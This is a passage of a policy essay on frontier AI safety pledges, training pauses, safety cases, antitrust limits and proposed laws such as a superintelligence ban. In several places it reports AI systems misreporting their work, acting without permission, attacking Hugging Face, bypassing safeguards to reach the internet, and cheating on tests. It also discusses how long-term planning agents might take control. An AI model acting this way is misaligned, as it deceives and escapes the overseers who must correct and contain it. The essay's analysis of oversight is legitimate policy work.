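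Anthropic's risk ratings are also difficult to use as proof because they aren't numerical. It rated the catastrophic risk from its July models "low", which could mean one chance in a hundred or one in 100,000, and a regulator with a threshold of 0.1% would accept only the second. In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic declined to set a target for risk because this would depend on information it didn't yet have. A risk can also be rated low because the model is unable to cause a catastrophe or is prevented from causing one, and such a rating doesn't show that the model is aligned.

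The best evidence that alignment tests can change a company's plans is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. A dishonest assistant is also a bad product, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but popular.

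OpenAI reasonably hopes to train later models from the same base, but this complicates any rule that lifts a ban when a model passes a test. Suppose the test passes 10% of misaligned models. If a company trains seven versions and all are misaligned, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. An inspector would need to know how many versions had failed and to reserve some tests for the version the company finally submits.

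### Safety cases before training continues

At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

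The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a plan in which developers would clean up their training tasks and penalise models for exploiting flaws in them. They would also improve containment, keep records that nobody can alter, and track how often a model recognises tests, stopping if the figure passed a set limit. This last rule is sensible even for a model that has never failed a test, because good results are weaker evidence of alignment when the model recognises that it is being tested.

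Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

This is the most practical of the current proposals, and it applies early enough to matter. Its weakness is that OpenAI's managers would decide whether OpenAI's own evidence was sufficient, without a published threshold. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, and they combine alignment with containment, so a company could satisfy a good part of them with a misaligned model if it contained the model well enough.

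On 30 November OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. That is a good place to start, because most other evidence depends on monitoring. But a model can be easy to monitor and still be misaligned, for example if it openly plans to cheat. InfoCom points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

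### Mathematical guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets a much higher standard. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will produce only those outcomes. For a program that controls the gates of a dam, the world model would describe how water flows in and out. The statement might be that the water level never exceeds ten metres, and the proof would cover every inflow that the model allows, including ones nobody had tested.

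Where a proof is possible, it gives stronger assurance than any amount of testing. But it is only as reliable as its description of the world, so a storm outside the model's range could still flood the valley. A proof about an agent that writes emails and software for strangers would need a model of how people respond and a precise definition of harm. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to prove mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world, and suggests aiming for a bound on the probability of a catastrophe. The safety case for Scientist AI derives such a bound, but from quantities that nobody can yet calculate.

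Guarantees are more realistic for the software around an agent than for the agent itself. Engineers have proved that some small programs do exactly what their specifications require, and a similar proof for a barrier between an agent and the internet would be valuable. It would support the argument that the agent can be controlled, but it wouldn't show what the agent's aims are.

### Expert agreement and public consent

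The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. It doesn't specify a technical test. The proposal to refrain covers a broader class of agents, but the same conditions could apply to them.

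Scientific agreement is a way of deciding whether the other kinds of evidence are good enough, so it can't replace them. Requiring it takes that decision away from the company. But choosing the scientists is difficult, because many of those who know most about frontier models work for the companies. A few determined sceptics could also block a consensus for years. A regulator could deal with these problems by naming a panel in advance and setting the majority it needs.

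Voters can't judge whether the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% or 1%, but they would bear it, so they are entitled to decide whether either risk is worth taking. OpenAI has accepted that some form of public consent is needed for AI that improves itself without human involvement. In September it wrote that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

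### If nobody can meet the standard

One objection to pausing until alignment is shown is that the pause would never end, because tests can't cover every situation, proofs don't extend to the real world, and experts rarely agree. The objection is correct if the law requires a company to show that its agent will behave as people intend in every possible situation.

Defenders of the proposal can reasonably reply that the standard should be lower, since no regulator asks an aircraft maker to prove that its planes can't crash. A company could show that an agent is acceptably safe for repairing software inside one firm, in jobs of up to an hour, and then use the results to apply for longer jobs or more access. Each permission would be limited, and the evaluator could withdraw it. There would be no single moment at which alignment had been shown, but progress would be possible and companies would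 have a reason to pay for the research. If the standard were impossible to meet, companies would instead spend their money on changing the law or avoiding it.

Giving an agent more freedom in small steps has its own risks. A hundred permissions that each look harmless could together produce an agent that no evaluator would have approved at the start, and an agent's behavior on one-hour jobs may be weak evidence of how it would behave over a year. At some level of capability, it may be impossible to make a good case for the next step.

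At that point, the proposal's supporters intend the ban not to end. They think that if no one can show such an agent is safe, that is a reason not to build it, however long that lasts. OpenAI's leaders have accepted something close to this for the most extreme systems. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

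## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

OpenAI's leaders can sincerely prefer never to build a superintelligence that people can't control and still start training a stronger agent. Their statement doesn't specify which system they would refuse to build or who would tell them to stop, so no one can tell whether the company is keeping its promise.

### The parts of a pledge

Suppose a company promises not to train any agent that could run a business alone for a month until outside reviewers accept its safety case. It will keep the promise whatever its rivals do, and it will pay $1 billion to a research fund if it breaks it. This imaginary pledge has six parts:

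- *What it forbids.* The company may not train the agent, so it can't build one for its own use and merely keep it off the market.
- *What triggers it.* The pledge applies once an agent could run a business alone for a month, which somebody has to measure.
- *Who decides.* Outside reviewers judge the evidence.
- *What ends it.* The company may go ahead when the reviewers accept the safety case, however long that takes.
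- *What happens on breach.* The company loses $1 billion.
- *Whether it depends on rivals.* It doesn't, so a careless competitor is no excuse.

No leading AI company appears to have made a pledge this complete. Most judge for themselves whether their promises apply, and they don't attach penalties for breaking them.

### From OpenAI's charter to Seoul

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would judge both the chance and the project's values, and it has never announced that a rival qualified.

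In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable, and that people would adapt better to gradually stronger systems than to one sudden jump.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. No leading company stopped training in response.

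Dario Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what anyone would have done with the extra months, since the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause with a fixed length, which might have expired before there was anything useful to study. But the objection gets weaker every year, and Amodei now calls current models an almost endless source of insight.

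OpenAI's leaders were open to joint limits in 2023, although they rejected a permanent stop. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports that in May they suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability. They added that halting development would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was the first detailed attempt by a major company to say when it would stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-hand account by somebody who developed the idea with METR, explains that if a company's policy says it isn't safe to train a model with certain abilities without certain protections, its staff will hurry to build them. Supporters also hoped governments would later copy the measures that worked.

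The policy sorted models into safety levels. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but no more reliably or in more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. If Anthropic couldn't apply the protections for level 3 immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes an early test of the policy. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that the nearly finished Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people build biological weapons. Rivals were about to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released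 it slightly late. The policy therefore changed what the company did under commercial pressure, though Amodei found even this delay "painful". It remains unknown what he would have done if the tests had gone badly and the fix had taken a year.

That May, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the level 3 protections, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports. The protections were in place by then, so Anthropic could release the model with them.

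At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, jointly made a similar promise. Each would publish limits beyond which a severe risk was intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those limits. Of the joint pledges by many companies, this one comes closest to the proposal to refrain, because it covers development and doesn't expire. Its weakness is that each company sets its own limits and judges its own models. Anthropic still lists the Seoul commitments among its pledges.

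OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before the company releases a model with High capability in a dangerous field, and also during the development of a model with Critical capability. But the framework allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025), so a less careful company could lead OpenAI to loosen its own rules.

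### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its main reason was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help.

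The argument about competition is serious, and the same problem makes building agents the safer choice for a company that doesn't trust its rivals. The argument about unclear tests is weaker. If a company had to show that a system is safe, an unclear result would count against the company, which would have to wait for a better test.

Anthropic's policy now lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Anthropic attributes the difference to the limits of what a single developer can do. It still makes a narrower promise to delay development as needed if it has a significant lead and the catastrophic risk is serious. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart,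 so such a delay could rarely last longer than that.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it rests mainly on trust in the company. He thinks the most important commitments are the regular risk reports, the published plan for safety work, and the points at which the chief executive, the chief scientist, the board or the trust that helps govern the company could veto a big advance in capability. Everyone who could veto belongs to Anthropic or its governing bodies, although the trust's members don't own shares in the company.

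Under the new policy, when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that the company failed to do this on time for Claude Mythos. Even if the complaint is correct, the critic can do little more than publish it. An American regulator might in principle treat a broken public promise as deceptive marketing, but the case would be difficult because the company may rewrite the policy whenever it likes.

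### Calls and pauses in the summer of 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a way for AI laboratories to pause together. Fudan University describes the proposal as a conditional, collective pause in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would suspend work at the same time, under effective verification. Both the United States and China would therefore have to take part.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* objects that Anthropic gave up its last binding commitment, raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filed to go public before warning that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building. The timing is awkward, but an offer to stop if everyone else stops can still help when companies would hold back if they trusted each other. The offer also requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds a way to check compliance,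 which nobody had done.

In July, the frontier companies signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) calls "pacing" the blander term and notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

OpenAI and Anthropic did both pause some training that summer. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic then disclosed its own pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The models involved were running without their usual cyber safeguards as part of a test.

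Unlike most pledges, Anthropic's pause had a stated condition for ending it. Axios reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects as part of its own security effort. Both companies were responding to accidents. No rule written in advance required either to pause, and neither promised to do so again after the next accident.

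### Pacing in September

In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea of pacing into a plan. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees), that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

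Sam Altman made the same distinction. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* he says that progress will remain rapid, but slower than it could be because safety cases and monitoring take time. He also criticises the older company policies, including OpenAI's, for focusing on finished models and paying too little attention to what happens during development. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this criticism is right.

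Later that month, OpenAI paused again, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company did this because an internal model had bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By November it was releasing new frontier models again.

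At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord has no legal force, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment to self-police. The auditor could still help by finding problems that a company's staff missed or chose not to report. But the accord doesn't forbid any class of system, so a company could comply with it while building the most capable agent it can.

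Altman told the UN Security Council that month that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* also cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models. Those releases are consistent with Altman's statement if the companies believed they had a strong case for each model, but the companies themselves decided how strong the case had to be.

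### The two statements of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both published new statements on 30 November. Anthropic's contains more that a company could be caught breaking.

Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident caused the delay.

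Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how Anthropic is using the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before adopting major new training methods, it also plans to assess whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

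The other new measure is a 14-day waiting period during which Anthropic may not use a newly trained model to improve later ones. It applies to each model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that safety and security work is exempt, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

The exemption is reasonable, since a better model may be more useful for finding security holes, but it needs a clear boundary. For example, if an agent has learned to cheat on its software tests, repairing those tests makes the next model more honest and probably a better programmer too. Anthropic decides whether the exemption covers that work. It also decides whether a model advances the frontier. The period begins only after training, which leaves open what staff may do with a partly trained version.

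Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The internal delay got less attention than the 14 days, but it may matter more because it affects the company's own research.

OpenAI's statement is a proposal for the whole industry. It calls for proof of safeguards before each capability threshold and for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Those limits would apply even to a system whose goals were exactly what its developers intended. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) gives the reason that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. People might be unable to follow what it was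 doing well enough to change course. These limits go further than the proposal to refrain, which would let a company build any agent whose alignment it had shown.

In most other respects it asks for less, since the figures and the means of enforcement are still missing. Altman says that the limits could rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities grow, and that the details will matter a lot. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first draft, but he is right that no such limits bind OpenAI today.

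Neither company promises to stop building agents or to wait until someone shows they are aligned. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

That last promise reverses the burden of proof in the proposal to refrain, because Anthropic would continue until it became convinced that nobody can build AI safely. Most current evidence shows neither that advanced agents are safe nor that they can't be, so Anthropic could continue under the promise but would have to stop under the proposal.

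### The pledges compared

None of these pledges sets a penalty for breach, so the table has no column for it.

| Pledge | What it restricts | Trigger | Who decides | What ends it | Depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Competing with a careful project | The project nears general AI | OpenAI | Terms agreed with the project | Yes |
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | Immediate | Companies, or else governments | At least six months | Yes |
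| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Training or release without matching safeguards | Capability threshold | Anthropic | Safeguards in place | Mostly not |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Building or releasing a model with intolerable risks | Each company's own limits | Each company | Risks below the limits | No |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Release, and at the top level development, without safeguards | Capability threshold | OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards | Partly |
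| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Going ahead while well in front | Serious catastrophic risk | Anthropic | A strong safety argument, or a lost lead | Yes |
| Anthropic's call, June 2026 | Frontier development | Not settled | Companies and governments | Not settled | Yes |
| Pacing the Frontier letter, July 2026 | No specific ban reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Joint statement |
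| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Some training | Security incidents | OpenAI | Two weeks, then OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | No |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | Some training | Security incidents | Anthropic | Security criteria for reassigned teams | No |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Nothing yet, but admits evaluators | Immediate | Anthropic | No end date | Only the later steps |
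| White House accord, September 2026 | No class of system | None | Companies, with auditors | No end date reported | Joint agreement |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model | A higher safety standard | Anthropic | January, if satisfied | No |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Using a new model to improve later ones | Each frontier model | Anthropic | 14 days | No |
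| OpenAI's proposed limits, November 2026 | Passing a threshold without proven safeguards | Thresholds not yet set | Not settled | Evidence of safeguards | Meant for all companies |

Pledges that a company keeps whatever its rivals do tend to last only a short time or to use limits the company sets for itself. Pledges that would stop frontier development for long mostly depend on everyone else doing the same. This is roughly what one would expect if companies are willing to make small sacrifices for safety on their own, but large ones only if others make them too.

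### How much time the measures buy

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the 14-day waits would slow Anthropic very little. He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from improving itself and taking control. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks that slowing to 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison.

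Even 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström partly recognises, because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait, whereas Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, 14 days of work with the old model is equivalent to 14 / 1.2, or about 11.7, days with the new one. Each wait therefore delays progress by about 2.3 days, or 14 days over six generations. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be seven days per model, or 42 in all.

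By the same calculation, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose at first would set a company back 10 to 15 days per model if each model were a 20% improvement on the last. Such a waiting period restrains a company most when the improvements are big, which is also when the danger is greatest, but only weakly in ordinary times.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, which is a better defence of the rule than the time it adds. If the model turned out to be badly misaligned, its developers would have two weeks to find out before it wrote any of the code that trains the next one. That would help, but two weeks may not be enough. OpenAI had more than five weeks between the first sighting of its agents' message board and the attack on Hugging Face, and still didn't prevent the attack.

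The delay to pretraining is more substantial. Amodei points out that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. But during those weeks Anthropic can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, and its researchers can plan a better training run. The next model may therefore be less than six weeks late, or it may be better when it comes.

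Amodei also says setbacks in releasing models have been costly. Anthropic's investors seem to have taken the news calmly. The share price was up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but it doesn't suggest that a six-week delay would ruin a frontier company.

### Whether one company should stop alone

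Häggström's larger complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt even the 60 to 90 days without a guarantee that its rivals will do the same. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. He supports a position its advocates call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it against the writer Scott Alexander.

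If Anthropic is on track to destroy the world, Häggström's principle is hard to dispute. But Amodei denies that it is, so the principle alone can't settle their disagreement. It is also unclear how much delay Anthropic would achieve by stopping. OpenAI would still be building, and might hire many of the people who left. Stopping would mainly remove one competitor and send a warning. A warning from a company that gave up its main business because it thought the work was too dangerous would be much harder to dismiss than an essay, though a government could still fail to act on it.

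Amodei thinks Anthropic does more good by staying among the leading AI companies, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits this account, although recruitment may have had little to do with it.

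Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to go faster by competing to build the strongest model, and to be more careful by improving its safety practices. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still influence others, though less powerfully. This weakens the case for staying at the very front but not for staying in business.

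Mowshowitz also criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that companies can build AI safely and that Anthropic would notice if they couldn't. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, his objection to a pause would be the difficulty of getting others to agree, which better ways of verifying compliance could overcome. Otherwise, better verification wouldn't change his mind, because he would still think the benefits of AI were worth the risk.

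### A delay that outsiders can't see

People outside Anthropic can't easily tell a voluntary delay from an ordinary one. Companies often move training runs because chips arrive late or the data isn't ready, and Anthropic had not published a binding date for this one. The waiting period is even harder to observe, since it concerns how employees use a model inside the company. Outsiders would need internal records to know whether a researcher used the new model on day ten to improve its successor.

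Rival companies have the same difficulty. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". A company that can't tell whether its rivals are holding back may reasonably suspect that it is the only one doing so.

Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. They could report whether Anthropic kept to the 14 days if they have access to the relevant records and permission to publish their findings. Until an evaluator has done so, the two measures depend on trust in Anthropic. That trust has some basis, because the company would be badly embarrassed if an employee revealed that it had ignored a rule its chief executive announced. But the risk of embarrassment works best against clear breaches, and the company could easily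 use the rule's exemption for safety work as an excuse.

### When competitors may agree to slow down

If companies would accept long pauses only together, they could agree to pause jointly, but competition law makes this risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements between rivals to limit what they produce are among the most suspect. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, who would have less choice and might pay more if the two companies agreed not to train a better model before June.

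Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is unsafe. Regulators have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US government sued the leading American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

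A court might well treat AI companies differently from those carmakers, because the carmakers were holding back a technology that protected people and the AI companies would be holding back one that might harm people. But no court seems to have ruled on a joint pause in AI, so a company's lawyers would have to advise it without a precedent, and private plaintiffs in the United States can claim three times their losses.

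Amodei says some of the most effective kinds of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption from competition law to begin. They are probably both right, because they are talking about different measures. A company can adopt safety cases, admit auditors or delay its own model without anyone's permission. Companies can usually develop a common safety test, and they can lobby together for a law. They risk breaking competition law when they agree on a date, a limit on training or a ceiling on capability. Even a public offer to stop if a named rival stops could look like an invitation to make an illegal agreement.

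A government could remove the obstacle in several ways:

- Congress could exempt agreements that limit dangerous AI development. This would give the most certainty, but a broad exemption would let the leading companies protect their position from newcomers. A narrow one could exclude prices and customers, expire after a few years and require an official at every meeting.
- The US Justice Department could review a proposed agreement and say whether it intended to challenge it. This would be faster, but the answer wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, and the department could change its mind.
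- The president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against competition claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It would have to find that AI threatened national defence.
- The government could set the limit itself. Companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other, so the problem mostly disappears.

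An exemption would only permit companies to agree. Meta or xAI could still refuse to sign, and any signatory could leave when its rivals began to catch up.

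## Proposals to make the requirement law

A statute would bind Meta and xAI whether or not they agreed to it, and they could not withdraw when a rival began to catch up. It could also set penalties for violations and put someone outside the company in charge of judging the evidence of alignment.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office bases its argument for a law largely on the companies' own words. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the office said major AI companies had stated they would halt or pause if their technology became difficult to operate safely or outran their safeguards, but complained that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. The complaint was a bit harsh in September 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic had just paused some of their training, although each company had decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

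A penalty has to be large to change such decisions. If a breach would earn a company G and the regulator has a chance q of catching it, a fine F outweighs the gain only when

q·F > G

If a forbidden agent would bring in $5 billion of extra profit and the regulator catches half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed $10 billion to deter the company. California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes at its July revenue rate. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from releasing an advanced system unless they take part in a federal evaluation. Its text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, but that minimum is under 1% of Anthropic's daily revenue, so a company might pay it rather than comply.

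### A ban on building long-term planners

Cohen and colleagues published the strictest proposal in *Science* in 2024. It would ban long-term planning agents above a capability limit set by a regulator, whether or not the company meant to sell the agent and no matter how well the agent did on tests.

The length of an agent's plan affects what it can gain by taking control. Suppose an agent's reward depends only on the next hour's work. It would probably take longer than an hour to break into the computer that records the reward and keep people from repairing it, so the agent would get more reward from honest work. An agent rewarded over a year has time to take control this way and months left to benefit.

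Cohen and colleagues also want strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents, which could include computing power and large pretrained models. Developers would report which of these resources they have and how they use them, so the regulator could step in before anyone finished a dangerous agent. For example, a company might be free to run a chat model but need permission to train it on projects that last six months.

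The article leaves the size of any penalty to lawmakers. It also sets no test that a company could pass to lift the ban, which makes the ban stricter than the proposal to refrain. A company could avoid the ban only by building a weaker agent or one that doesn't plan far ahead. If researchers found a reliable way to show alignment, a legislature would presumably have to amend the law.

### A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI

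The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from 3 September, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts.

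Twenty days later, the sponsors described the first part more narrowly. Their release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The earlier wording might have banned products already on sale, because the best current models match people on a broad range of tasks. The newer wording leaves unclear whether "human performance" means that of the average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and a model could outperform the average adult in most fields while still losing to the specialists.

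The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion would cover nearly every good chatbot, since a model that can write fiction can also write a lie. Someone would have to decide how much deception counts, and that decision could affect more companies than the ban on superintelligence itself.

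The bill goes well beyond product safety. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves.

The pause on developing advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has written its rules. Companies would then submit plans before development and get the department's approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

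The penalties are the heaviest in any of these proposals. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution, meaning the company would lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. Tom's Guide reports that the government could also seize assets and intellectual property, and that certain decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The threat of prison may deter managers who would accept a large fine as a cost of business, since they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

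Neither the bill's ban nor its pause is quite a requirement to show alignment. The ban would stay in force however strong the evidence of alignment, and the pause would end once the department had its rules, whatever researchers had learned by then. Those rules could still require proof of alignment. Depending on how strict the department was, it might refuse every agent without a strong safety case or approve them all after a week of tests.

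### Testing before release, then limits on speed

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would let a company build a model but would give the government power to block its release. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The company would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. It would publish the results along with regular risk reports, and hire at least one qualified outside evaluator to publish a review.

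The government could then block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would be based on the company's worldwide annual revenue, so they would still matter as the company grew, and would increase with each repeat violation.

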